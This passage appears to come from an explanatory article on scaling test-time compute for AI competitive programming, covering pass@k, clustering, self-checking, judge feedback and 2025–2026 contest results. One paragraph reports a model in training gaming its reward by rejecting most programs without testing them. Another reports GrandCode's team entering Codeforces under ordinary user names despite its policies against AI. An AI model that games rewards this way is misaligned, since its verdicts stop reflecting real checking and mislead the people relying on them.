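Going from 1 attempt to 10 adds 22 points, and going from 10 to 100 adds 23. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 4, because by then the model has solved nearly every problem it can solve at all. It can solve at most 67% of the problems, however many attempts it makes. Extending the trend from the first 100 attempts as a straight line on a logarithmic chart would wrongly predict 85% at 1,000.

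Real success rates vary more from problem to problem, and the curve bends more gradually. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the curve's shape to the problems that a model very rarely solves. If there are enough of these, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts shrinks roughly as k^(−α), a result that *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) also derives. Each tenfold increase in attempts then removes the same fraction of the remaining failures, so the pass rate rises by fewer percentage points each time.

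In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) work out α for the beta-binomial, the model of clustered answers that fitted o4-mini's ICPC results. For those results, α is about 0.2, so a tenfold increase in attempts removes 37% of the failures. Pass@k would rise from 44% at five attempts to about 64% at 50, 77% at 500 and 86% at 5,000.

This is a long extrapolation from five attempts per problem, and the beta-binomial assumes that every problem has some chance of being solved. Data can rarely settle whether that assumption is true. Even 5,000 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.06%, so a ceiling measured by sampling always depends on the number of samples.

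To measure pass@k, researchers usually draw more than k samples and calculate what a random k of them would have achieved. With N samples for a problem, of which c are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 100 programs are correct, for example, pass@10 is 19%.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used this estimate with 10,000 samples per problem. On CodeContests, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. For the Llama 3 and Gemma models, the share of problems solved rose nearly log-linearly with the number of samples over several orders of magnitude. But the older Pythia models solved none of the problems, even with 10,000 samples.

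### Why programs cannot simply vote

Pass@k assumes a perfect judge that picks the correct answer. When no such judge is available, a common method for mathematics is majority voting, which takes the most frequent final answer. This works because correct attempts all give the same number, while wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

Voting stops improving long before pass@k does. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, where pass@k rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried choosing an answer by voting and with reward models, which are trained to score answers. Over the same range, the one of these methods that gained most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

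Bay and Yearick explain the difference. With enough samples, the model's most common answer wins the vote, whether or not it is right. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, a vote over thousands of samples will almost always pick the wrong answer, even though hundreds of the samples are correct.

Voting is also hard to apply to programs, because two correct ones almost never match as text. They may use different variable names or different algorithms. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) ruled out voting on coding tasks because they had no efficient way to tell whether two answers were equivalent.

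Behavioral clustering gets around this by running every program on the same test inputs and grouping those whose outputs all match. The system doesn't need to know the correct outputs. On the seven peaks in the *Triple Peaks* example, programs that answer 3 would go into one group and programs that answer 2 into another, and further inputs would split the groups again. The system can then submit one program from each group instead of wasting submissions on near-copies.

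If none of the inputs triggers a program's rare bug, the grouping puts that program in the same group as correct ones. Correct programs can also end up in different groups when a problem has many valid answers, as in the part of *Triple Peaks* that asks for a range with many triples.

### From AlphaCode to o3

Sampling on this scale began with DeepMind's AlphaCode, which Li, Choi and colleagues tested on Codeforces problems in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). They had it write up to a million programs per problem, half in Python and half in C++, and varied the prompt to make the programs more diverse. About 99% failed the example tests in the problem statement, but that could still leave thousands. A separate model then generated more test inputs, and programs that gave the same outputs were clustered together. AlphaCode submitted one program from each of the ten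 largest clusters. The team thought large clusters were more likely to be correct because correct programs behave alike, while wrong ones can fail in many ways.

With ten submissions per problem, the best version solved 21.0% of 117 validation problems from 1,000 samples, 26.2% from 10,000, 31.8% from 100,000 and 34.2% from a million. The last tenfold increase added about three problems, which is too few to establish by itself that the gains were flattening, but the curves for several model sizes also flattened slightly at high budgets. Pass@k flattened less, which suggests that choosing the submissions was part of the difficulty. When the team picked ten programs at random without filtering, extra samples did not raise the solve rate.

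Some of AlphaCode's successes on these problems would not have counted in a contest. Li and colleagues manually checked one accepted program for each of 50 problems and found that 4% were wrong and 46% were wrong or too slow. Each extra sample is another chance for a faulty program to pass weak tests, so drawing many samples requires especially thorough tests. This is much less of a problem with the official IOI tests.

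A better model helped far more than extra samples. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode that was built on Gemini Pro and used another model to choose the best program from each of the ten largest clusters. With about 100 samples per problem, it matched AlphaCode's performance with a million. With a million samples, it solved 43% of 77 recent Codeforces problems, compared with 25% for AlphaCode.

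OpenAI built a similar system for the 2024 IOI around o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes how it worked:

1. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs from a version of the problem that left out the other subtasks.
2. It also wrote programs to generate random test inputs, and others to check whether those inputs obeyed the rules of the subtask. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it.
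3. The system clustered the programs by their outputs on 256 such inputs. It ranked the clusters using a learned scoring model and the programs' failures on tests.
4. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtask. Once it had solved an easier subtask, it could discard any program for a harder one that disagreed with that solution on the easier inputs.

The pipeline earned 213 points, while 50 random picks earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi's programs would have earned 362.

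A few months later, o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems with almost none of these procedures. It worked from the full problem statement, and OpenAI submitted the 50 of its 1,024 answers that had used the most compute. o3 did part of the checking while reasoning. For problems that were hard to verify, it often wrote a slow brute-force program and compared the outputs with those of its fast program before answering.

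### What the choice of long answers shows

OpenAI did not report what 50 random or 50 short answers from o3 would have scored, so o3's score does not show that its longest answers were its best. Comparing o3 with o1-ioi doesn't show this either, because o3 was a much stronger model.

Choosing answers poorly also matters less with 50 submissions. If 5% of a model's answers to a problem are correct, 50 random picks include a correct one 92% of the time. If the longest answers were correct only half as often, 50 of them would still include a correct one 72% of the time. The choice matters even less under the IOI rules, because different submissions can earn points on different subtasks. OpenAI's result therefore shows that long answers were good enough, and it is compatible with the finding in mathematics that longer answers to the same question are less often correct.

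NVIDIA later ran the missing comparison on another model, GPT-OSS-120B. With 5,000 programs for each IOI 2025 subtask, submitting those with the longest traces earned 277.36 points, while submitting random ones earned 300.10. This is compatible with the o3 result, partly because the two tests submitted very different percentages of their programs. OpenAI submitted the longest 5% of o3's answers. NVIDIA's 50 submissions per problem were the longest 0.15% of about 32,500 programs, where loops and failed searches are likely to be common.

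When NVIDIA raised the token limit, the best score available from 5,000 GPT-OSS-120B programs kept rising up to the model's maximum of about 120,000 tokens, whereas the best score for Qwen3-235B-A22B stopped improving at about 48,000. Some of GPT-OSS-120B's correct answers evidently required long reasoning traces, even though its longest traces were less likely to lead to correct answers.

### How GenCluster works

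These tests come from *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, which NVIDIA researchers posted in October 2025 and revised in April 2026. Their system, GenCluster, broadly follows o1-ioi's pipeline, but it uses a model that anyone can download, and the researchers describe their method in full.

GPT-OSS-120B generates 5,000 C++ programs for each of the 39 subtasks in the six problems. As with o1-ioi, each prompt covers a single subtask. The system discards any program that doesn't compile.

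For each subtask, the model writes 100 input generators and 100 validators. The system collects 100 inputs that at least 75% of the validators accept, then groups programs with identical outputs on all 100 into clusters. It discards any cluster whose programs crash or print nothing on even one input.

**Tournament.** The program with the longest trace represents its cluster. Each representative faces ten randomly chosen opponents, and GPT-OSS-120B picks the better program in each match. Language-model judges can favor the answer shown last, so the system randomizes the order. The system ranks the representatives by number of wins.

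The system starts with the last subtask, which is usually the hardest. It submits one program from each cluster in order of rank, then returns to the top cluster for another. When a subtask has full marks, the system moves on to the next. It stops after 50 submissions per problem.

The tournament is the main difference from earlier systems, and it used half of the test-time compute. Writing the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, or roughly 37,000 per program, and judging them took another 7.3 billion.

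### Scores and ablations

GenCluster scored 446.75 of 600 points on the 2025 IOI problems with 5,000 programs per subtask. That is just above the gold threshold of 438.3 and would have ranked 26th among the contestants. With 50 programs per subtask it scored 332.27, so the hundredfold increase added 114 points, or about 17 per doubling. Scores rose steadily at the budgets in between.

The top score comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five. Its 8.45-point margin over the gold threshold is therefore weak evidence that the system would win gold reliably, though the upward trend does not depend on that margin.

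The team also replaced the tournament with simpler rules, using the same 5,000 programs per subtask and the same limit on submissions.

| How the system chose its submissions | IOI 2025 score |
|---|---|
| Longest traces | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters | 299.87 |
| Random programs | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs agreed most with those of all programs | 314.22 |
| GenCluster's tournament | 446.75 |

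Choosing from the largest clusters, as AlphaCode does, did no better here than chance, probably because correct programs are rare on the hardest subtasks and programs that share a common mistake can easily form a larger cluster. Majority voting adapted to programs, with votes counted separately for each test output, added only 14 points.

The random score also shows how much the benefit of sampling depends on how programs are chosen. Fifty random picks from a large pool are no better than fifty from a small one, so without a useful way to choose, nearly all the extra programs would be wasted. GenCluster scored higher with 50 programs per subtask than random selection did with 5,000.

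Smaller changes to the tournament mattered less. Results were slightly worse when clusters were ranked by average score instead of wins, or when a random program represented each cluster instead of the one with the longest trace. The second result suggests that trace length is a better guide among programs that behave alike than across the whole pool. Playing more than ten matches per cluster improved results little further, perhaps because the judge keeps making the same mistakes.

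Using more test inputs separated correct programs from wrong ones more cleanly, but it also produced more and smaller clusters, which made it harder to find the right cluster within 50 submissions.

### The selection gap

According to NVIDIA's article *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve Gold Medal at IOI 2025* (2025), the 5,000 programs per subtask would have earned 499.51 points with unlimited submissions, about 53 more than the actual submissions earned. This selection gap grew with the number of programs because the actual score rose more slowly than the score possible with unlimited submissions.

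GenCluster's ranking was good but had little room for error. For 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the top 50 clusters. But the 50 submissions have to cover all of a problem's subtasks, so each gets fewer than eight on average, and a correct program ranked 30th could easily go unsubmitted.

GenCluster's gap was still small compared with o1-ioi's. For each system, random picks give a lower reference point and unlimited submissions give an upper one. GenCluster covered about 74% of the distance between them, and o1-ioi about 28%. The comparison is rough because the systems used different models and problems, but it suggests that selection had improved considerably.

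About 100 of the 153 points GenCluster missed were beyond every program in its pool, so better selection alone would not have given it a perfect score. It earned only 22.09 of 100 points on *Migrations*. Better selection could have recovered only about 53 points across the whole contest, so at least 25 of the roughly 78 points lost on *Migrations* must have been out of reach. A few thousand more samples might find some of them, but if the model's chance of solving those subtasks is close to zero, the extra samples would mostly just use more compute.

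Newer models reach the same level with far fewer programs. Ficek and colleagues measured the best score achievable with 200 attempts per problem, again with unlimited submissions. Their smaller model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, went from 291 points with one attempt to 461 with 200, and the larger Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC went from 304 to 505. The gap between them therefore grew from 13 points to 44. AlphaCode's larger models similarly gained more from each increase in samples.

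Ultra-CC therefore needed 1,200 programs across the six problems to match what GPT-OSS-120B had achieved with 195,000. Some of the reduction comes from the prompt, which showed Ultra-CC all the subtasks at once, so one program could score on several. Ultra-CC is also a much larger model that uses more compute per token, so the reduction in compute is smaller than the program counts imply.

Systems can also narrow the selection gap by submitting in rounds and using each round's results to guide the next. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which chose its submissions over many rounds, scored 439.28 on the 2025 problems within 2,000 generations and 507.66 within 5,000.

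## Repeated checking and correction

Correction in rounds gives a model an earlier program and a report of what is wrong with it, so the next attempt can build on that program. In independent sampling, the model writes each program without seeing the others.

Feedback on a program can come from the model's own check or from the contest judge, if the system submits the program and passes the result back to the model. Both use more test-time compute, but only the judge adds information, because it runs the program on hidden tests. Any gain from self-checking therefore comes from compute alone, while a gain from judge feedback comes from both compute and information that the model could not see.

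An accept-or-reject verdict from the judge carries at most one bit of information, and a rejection that the system expected with 90% probability carries only about 0.15 bits. An IOI score can carry more. If a problem has seven subtasks and programs solve them in order of difficulty, the score has eight possible values and carries up to three bits. It also shows which subtasks still lack points.

### A model that checks its own programs

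Zhang and colleagues, whose training runs had become too expensive to extend to longer traces, built a system that relies entirely on self-checking. It runs up to 16 separate threads per problem, and each thread works as follows:

1. The model writes a program.
2. In eight separate calls, the same model reasons about whether the program is correct and gives a verdict.
3. If all eight verdicts approve the program, the thread stops.
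4. Otherwise the system picks one of the negative verdicts at random, and the model revises the program in light of its reasoning.
5. The thread returns to step 2, for up to 16 rounds in total.

At the end, the system ranks the programs from all rounds by number of approving verdicts and submits the top one. If several programs tie, it submits the one from the earliest round, because a mistaken verdict can lead the model to break a correct program.

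Such needless revisions may be common. After training to judge programs, the model accepted about 96% of correct ones. If its errors were independent, all eight verdicts would approve a correct program only 72% of the time (0.96⁸), and the model would revise the other 28%. Ranking all the versions lets the system return to the original.

Zhang and colleagues based the verdicts on reading the code rather than running it, because reliable test generators and reference solutions are themselves hard to write. In preliminary experiments, adding unit tests improved the results further.

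### Gains per doubling

The team tested the system on the 456 AetherCode problems. The last column of the table gives b, the percentage points gained per doubling of tokens since the row above.

| System | Tokens per problem | Problems solved | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, no checking | 60,000 | 34% | – |
| One thread, a few rounds | 160,000 | 49% | 10.6 |
| One thread, at its plateau | 500,000 | 55% | 3.6 |
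| 16 threads, up to 16 rounds each | 7.6 million | 61% | 1.5 |

The first value, for example, is

b = (49 − 34) / log₂(160,000 / 60,000) ≈ 15 / 1.4 ≈ 10.6

b falls by a factor of seven, whereas it would stay constant on a log-linear trend. This is clear evidence of flattening. The accuracies and token counts are approximate, but even if each difference in accuracy were off by two points, the three ranges for b would not overlap.

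The number of tokens needed for each additional solved problem rises much faster than b falls. It is about 0.7 million in the first step, 5.7 million in the second and 118 million in the third.

A single thread stopped improving at about 55%, but adding threads raised the score to 61%, so the plateau came from the method rather than the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different threads explore different strategies. A thread that starts with a poor idea may use all its rounds trying to repair it, while another starts with a different idea.

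The token counts are averages, and token use varied widely between problems. Sixteen threads of 16 rounds allow 256 programs, which at 60,000 tokens each would take 15 million tokens, not counting checking. The average was half that, so many threads must have stopped early or produced much shorter revisions.

### Revising or starting again

The team also tried up to 16 threads with one round each, where the model wrote several independent programs and used its verdicts only to choose among them. At 160,000 tokens, this approach solved about 45% of the problems, compared with 49% for one thread that revised its work. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, which lets the model correct specific errors instead of starting again without it.

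Early stopping could also explain part of the difference. A single thread stops once all eight verdicts are positive, so it uses fewer tokens on easy problems and more on hard ones. The parallel version writes the same number of programs for every problem, even if the first one was fine. A parallel version that stopped at the first unanimously approved program would be a fairer comparison.

These results come from a model that practiced the whole procedure during reinforcement learning, with a reward for each program that passed the tests and each correct verdict. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a model that had learned to judge and to write programs in separate stages. When each model wrote a single program, the one trained on the whole procedure scored 34% and the other scored 38%. The first model caught up at about 2 million tokens and finished at 61%, against 60% for the other.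 The final difference could easily be due to chance, but the four-point deficit had disappeared, so single-attempt accuracy does not fully predict how well a model will use a large budget.

How the team did this training mattered more than whether they did it. The successful version compared the reward for each step with the average reward for the same step in other attempts. A version that used a single average for writing, revising and judging reached only about 51%, although the team tested it with at most eight threads of eight rounds.

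### How well models judge programs

To test how much the verdicts limited the system, Zhang and colleagues had an early version of the model write eight programs per problem and choose one without revising any. It solved about 43% of the problems with one verdict per program and about 48% with eight. A perfect judge would have reached 54%, the model's pass@8. The team concludes that the main bottleneck is the model's ability to tell right programs from wrong ones.

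Extra verdicts cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently. If each reading of a wrong program had an independent 10% chance of approving it, eight readings would all approve it about once in 100 million cases. But if a program contains a subtle bug that the model misses in 90% of readings, all eight will approve it about 43% of the time.

Checking also becomes less reliable as problems get harder, even if the model's error rates in checking stay the same. Suppose a model accepts 96% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. If half its programs are correct, 91% of the programs it accepts are right, but if only one in 20 is correct, that share falls to about a third.

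The full system's 61% is about equal to the separately trained model's pass@16. With a perfect judge, that model could have reached the same score by writing 16 programs per problem, which takes about 1 million tokens. Self-checking used 7.6 million tokens per problem, so working without a judge took about seven times as many.

The separately trained model solved about 73% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), compared with 60% when it checked and revised its own work. The full system therefore failed to return a correct program for about 60 problems that the model could solve by repeated sampling.

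Pass@256 rose during training from under 60%. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a study of mathematics in which reinforcement learning did not extend what the base model could solve. They suggest that programming problems allow a wider variety of solutions for the model to find during training. The rise also matters for self-checking, because a checker can only choose correct programs that the model can write.

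In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well language models can tell whether a program is correct. They collected 900 programs written by people and language models for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests, and one third of the programs were correct. On the harder problems, GPT-OSS-120B judged 66.9% of the programs correctly from reading alone, almost the same score that a checker would get by rejecting everything. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 82.4%, and the best model reached 90.8%.

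Deng and colleagues then trained a 35-billion-parameter model, Arbiter, to test programs by running them. It receives the problem and the program but not the official tests. To flag a possible fault, it has to describe the fault and write code that generates an input on which the program fails.

The initial reward credited only correct verdicts. Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could earn rewards by rejecting most of them without testing anything. Its tool calls fell from about five per program to less than one, and its accuracy on a validation set stayed between 56% and 58%. For faulty programs, the final reward gave most of the credit for finding a valid input that broke the program.

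On the harder problems, this training raised verdict accuracy from 65.3% to 84.5% and the share of faulty programs for which the model found a failing input from 45.9% to 79.4%. A failing input proves that a program is wrong, but a program may still be wrong when the model finds none. Running code is therefore more useful for correcting programs than for deciding when to stop.

### Feedback from the contest judge

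NVIDIA's GenCorrect uses the contest judge instead of self-checking. Its first round goes through three steps:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs, and the system discards any that do not compile.
2. The system selects ten programs whose code differs as much as possible. It groups the rest around them and picks one program from each group by simple features, such as whether the code looks complete and how long it is.
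3. It submits the ten programs and records the best score so far on each subtask.

In the next round, the prompt includes the best program from the last round and three others, chosen to cover the subtasks that still lack points. It also lists each program's scores, along with the best score so far and the maximum score for each subtask. The model must choose one unsolved subtask to work on, but it may ignore the earlier programs and start again. Ficek and colleagues had also included examples of revised solutions in the models' training data.

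The table shows average scores on the 2025 IOI problems, where the gold threshold was 438.3 out of 600.

| Method | Programs per problem | Submissions per problem | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single program | 1 | 1 | 291 | 304 |
| GenCorrect, one round | 200 | 10 | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| GenCorrect, five rounds | 1,000 | 50 | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| Independent samples | 200 | 200 | 461 | 505 |

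Four more rounds raised the score of the small model, Nano-CC, by 107.6 points and that of the large model, Ultra-CC, by 158.1. Nano-CC passed the gold threshold in the fourth round and Ultra-CC in the third.

Five rounds of GenCorrect earned about the same score as submitting 200 independent samples. They used a quarter of the submissions but up to five times as many programs, so the method saves submissions, which the IOI limits, but not compute. The result also provides little evidence that feedback led the models to solutions they could not otherwise have found. Both models would probably have scored higher with 1,000 independent samples and unlimited submissions.

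### How much the feedback adds

Some of the rise from the first round to the fifth came from extra attempts rather than feedback. The later rounds added 800 programs and 40 submissions. Since the IOI keeps the best score on each subtask, even submissions made without feedback would have raised the total.

If the scores for independent samples rise evenly with each doubling from 1 program to 200, 50 random programs would score roughly 417 points for Nano-CC and 452 for Ultra-CC. GenCorrect scored about 50 points more than these estimates with each model. The true curve probably flattens toward 200 samples, in which case 50 random programs would score higher than estimated and GenCorrect's advantage would be smaller.

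The same estimate gives about 365 and 391 points for ten random programs. GenCorrect's first round scored slightly lower with Nano-CC and much lower with Ultra-CC, so its rule for choosing programs seems no better than chance. A better first selection might therefore help as much as another round of feedback.

Ficek and colleagues think Ultra-CC, the larger model, gained more because it both writes a stronger pool of programs and uses feedback more effectively. The first explanation is well supported, since Ultra-CC's lead over Nano-CC widens as the two draw more independent samples. But much of its larger gain between rounds may reflect its poor first round, and by the rough estimate, feedback helped both models about equally.

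A direct test would be to run GenCorrect for five rounds without the scores in the prompt. Comparing the results with those of the normal version would show how much the feedback contributed.

An earlier NVIDIA system used many more rounds of correction. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter model up to 50 rounds per problem. In each round, the model wrote 20 programs for every unsolved subtask, and the system submitted only the most promising. The next prompt included up to five recent failures with their verdicts, along with correct programs for any solved subtasks. The limit of five was meant to keep the model from focusing too much on earlier failures.

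Over these rounds the model reached 343.37 points on the 2025 IOI problems, enough for a silver medal. It did best on *Triple Peaks*, with 90.37 points. Counting triples is worth only 70, so at least 20 points came from building ranges that contain many of them. That part suits repeated correction especially well because the score rises gradually as the construction improves, which lets the model tell whether a change helped. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that *Nemotron-Cascade*'s successor passed 86 points on the same problem within five rounds.

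### When a fresh attempt works better

Unlike independent sampling, correction ties the next program to one that has already failed, so it is worth using only if a revision is more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt. A revision has a good chance if the program has a small bug, but if the whole approach is wrong, the old program may lead the model to repeat that approach.

*ICPC-Eval* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Refine@K, the share of problems that a model solves within K attempts when it sees its previous program and some feedback after each failure. Like pass@k, it counts a problem as solved if any attempt passes, so the difference between the two scores isolates the effect of revising.

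The benchmark has 118 problems from 11 ICPC contests, 31 of them from World Finals or continental finals. After a compilation error, the model receives the compiler's message. If the program fails an example from the problem statement, the model receives the wrong output and the expected one. If the program fails a hidden test, the model receives only the type of error, as a human team would.

The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B solved more problems by revising than by sampling afresh, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, non-reasoning models built on the same base models, did better by sampling afresh. With feedback, DeepSeek-V3 solved five problems, all on the first attempt, so four rounds of feedback produced no further solutions. R1 solved 17 problems in an average of about two attempts each, close to the 1.95 attempts per solved problem that Xu and colleagues give for human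 teams.

In InteractBench, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that every model did better on their interactive problems with five fresh attempts than with five rounds of revision.

| Model | Five fresh attempts | Five rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 51.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 12.1% | 7.1% |
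| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 3.7% | 1.9% |

The gaps for the top two models are small enough to be chance, but revision clearly did not help them. The weakest models lost the most in relative terms. With reasoning off, Qwen3-14B solved only about half as many problems by revising as it did with a fresh attempt. Results on both benchmarks suggest that stronger reasoning makes revision more worthwhile, but they differ on whether revision then beats a fresh attempt.

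The type of problem may explain the disagreement. In an interactive problem, a program that makes the wrong queries may need a new strategy, and the verdict does not show which one. ICPC-Eval also gives the model the expected output when its program fails an example, which makes simple mistakes easy to fix. Systems such as GenCorrect can both correct earlier programs and start over, because they write many programs in each round and allow the model to ignore its earlier work.

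### Why the ICPC scores level off

GenCorrect helped much less on the 2025 ICPC problems. Nano-CC's average rose from 8.6 solved problems to 9.4 and began to level off after the third round. Ultra-CC's average rose from 9.0 to 9.6 in the second round and then plateaued.

These figures are averages of five runs and reflect small counts. Across all five runs, Ultra-CC solved three more problems and Nano-CC solved four more. After the second round, Ultra-CC still had 12 unsolved cases across the runs. If the system kept making ten submissions per unsolved case in each round, the next three rounds produced 360 more submissions without a net gain.

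Ficek and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail feedback gives the model less information than the IOI's subtask scores. This is plausible, since a rejected ICPC program gets the same verdict whether it is one bug away from a solution or uses a hopeless method. GenCorrect's prompt also directs the model to a subtask that lacks points, but ICPC problems have no subtasks.

The remaining problems may instead be beyond these models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes a test in which another model built on the same base as Nano-CC wrote up to 1,000 programs for each of the 12 problems and submitted those left after some filtering. It solved ten problems, eight of them within 100 submissions, but never B or G. Even after a thousand failures, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, but at that rate 50 submissions would probably not be enough.

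If ten problems is the practical ceiling, Nano-CC could gain at most 1.4 more problems after its first round, and Ultra-CC 1.0. Each gained about 60% of that. On that assumption, GenCorrect looks much more effective on the ICPC problems than the flat curves suggest. However, Ultra-CC is a far larger model, so its ceiling could be higher.

The scoring rules also make an early plateau more likely. ICPC gives no partial credit, so its curve could be flat even while the programs are improving.

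Other experiments suggest that brief verdicts help correct some errors. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) had four open models write a plan for each problem before the program. Revising only the code, with just the judge's verdicts as feedback, improved their scores more than revising only the plan. If this holds for GenCorrect, its first rounds would fix most of the coding errors and leave problems for which the model lacks the right method, which a verdict of "wrong answer" does little to help it find.

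More detailed feedback can still help. Deng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B revise its programs for the 2026 IOI problems with 50 submissions per problem. Its expected score was 334.6 with feedback from an online judge and 385.46 with Arbiter's diagnoses, which put it above the gold threshold of 361.12.

This supports the view that judges' reports leave out useful information, even when they include scores. But Arbiter could not see the hidden tests, so it had no extra information from the contest. It made its diagnoses by running and analyzing the program, which means more compute can make up for some of what the judge leaves out.

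For the 2025 ICPC problems, the evidence suggests that the models lack the ability to solve the last two, B and G, while limited feedback may explain why the averages stopped at 9.4 and 9.6 instead of 10. Giving GenCorrect a failing input with each rejected ICPC program would test this. If the scores rose to 10 and stopped, both explanations would be partly right. If the models also solved B and G, they would have been more capable than their plateau suggested.

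## Contest results and benchmark scores through 2026

NVIDIA's models leveled off at between nine and ten solved problems on the 2025 ICPC set. An OpenAI system had solved all twelve during the contest, so the plateau came from NVIDIA's models and method rather than the problems. AI systems have since come first in Codeforces rounds, won an AtCoder final with a full score, and beaten the best human score at the IOI.

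| Date | Contest | System | Result | Best human result | Compute disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | ICPC World Finals | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 | None |
| September 2025 | ICPC World Finals | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | 11 | None |
| March 2026 | Three Codeforces rounds | GrandCode | First in all three | – | None |
| July 2026 | AtCoder World Tour Finals | OpenAI | 8,300 of 8,300 points | 4,300 | None |
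| August 2026 | IOI | NVIDIA's Ultra-CC | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 | Up to 760 GPUs |

These results put any ceiling on scores above the level of the best human contestants. They show much less about how scores grow with compute, because each system ran once and only NVIDIA described its resources.

### The 2025 World Finals

OpenAI entered a group of general-purpose models, none of them trained specifically for the ICPC. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), they received the same PDF problem set and five-hour limit as the students. OpenAI researchers whom Willison quotes said that GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote programs, and that the experimental model chose which to submit. The models could run code but had no internet access.

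OpenAI's first submission was correct for 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. There were only eight rejections in the whole contest, so choosing which program to submit was hardly a bottleneck. The winning human team had ten rejections and solved one problem fewer. Conditions may not have been fully equal, since a commenter on jonathanirvings's Codeforces blog quoted a statement that OpenAI "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment".

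Google's Gemini system competed remotely under ICPC rules. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, describe several agents that each propose a program, test it, and revise it based on all the attempts. Gemini solved eight problems in 45 minutes and two more within three hours, then none in the last two hours. Its performance may have plateaued, but Lin and Cheng give no compute figures, so it is unclear how much reasoning the system did in those last two hours.

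University teams solved both problems that Gemini missed. No university team solved Problem C, but Gemini solved it within half an hour. The small NVIDIA model that failed B and G a thousand times also solved it, although it needed many more attempts than Gemini is likely to have made. People and models evidently don't always fail on the same problems, so human results are a poor guide to where a model's pass rate will level off.

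### GrandCode on Codeforces

In March 2026 a system from the company DeepReinforce came first in three Codeforces rounds within nine days. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Its main model is a large Qwen 3.5 model, and smaller models propose conjectures about a problem, summarize long traces and write tests. The March 28 win is the most impressive of the three because that round was open to both divisions, while the other two were Division 2 contests, which are meant for lower-rated contestants.

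Codeforces has policies against AI-generated content and may remove accounts it suspects of using AI. GrandCode competed under ordinary user names, and the team held back its full set of submissions until the human contestants had nearly finished. It still won the combined round with 15,008 points. It would have scored 16,511 if the team had submitted each program as soon as it was ready, not counting small penalties for rejected attempts.

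GrandCode also spends test-time compute in an unusual way, by training the model further on a single problem during the contest. When direct attempts fail, it repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several programs, with its earlier attempts, their scores and a summary of the strategies tried so far in the prompt.
2. The system scores each program on tests it has generated. A program that gives a wrong answer scores zero, and a correct one scores more the faster it runs.
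3. The system adjusts a small set of extra weights, so that the model becomes more likely to write programs like the best ones.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the aim is to raise the average reward. A contestant needs only one correct program, so GrandCode ranks the programs by reward and gives the one at rank j a weight proportional to

e^(−λj)

All programs get equal weight when λ is 0, and the best of four programs gets 64% of the weight when λ is 1. The team raises λ gradually because training on the single best program from the start would be unstable.

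The system solved 81 of 100 test problems without this extra training and 85 with it. On the 20 hardest problems, it solved 13 without the training and 15 with it. (The paper also gives the final system a difficulty-weighted score of 73.5 out of 100, which must be a mistake, since those counts imply at least 78.3.) The extra training gave the model more attempts at the problems it had failed. Li and colleagues do not compare this with giving an unchanged model the same number of attempts, so the extra attempts alone might explain the four additional problems solved.

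### Hours of work at the AtCoder final

The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring some of the world's best competitive programmers to Japan. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five problems worth 8,300 points and an exhibition match against an AI agent from OpenAI. The agent solved all five problems. The best human earned 4,300 points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), and no human finalist solved problem C or E.

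OpenAI's agent solved the first three problems in about an hour. After two hours, it had failed several times to solve D and E, the two hardest. It solved D after about three hours and E before the seven-hour contest ended, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In OpenAI's tests on earlier AtCoder contests, the agent had usually solved everything in under an hour.

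This is the clearest contest example of long effort improving results. Przemysław Dębiak, a programmer known as Psyho, had beaten an OpenAI model in AtCoder's 2025 final for open-ended problems. He observed that AI systems used to either solve a problem quickly or make no progress, and that this was no longer true.

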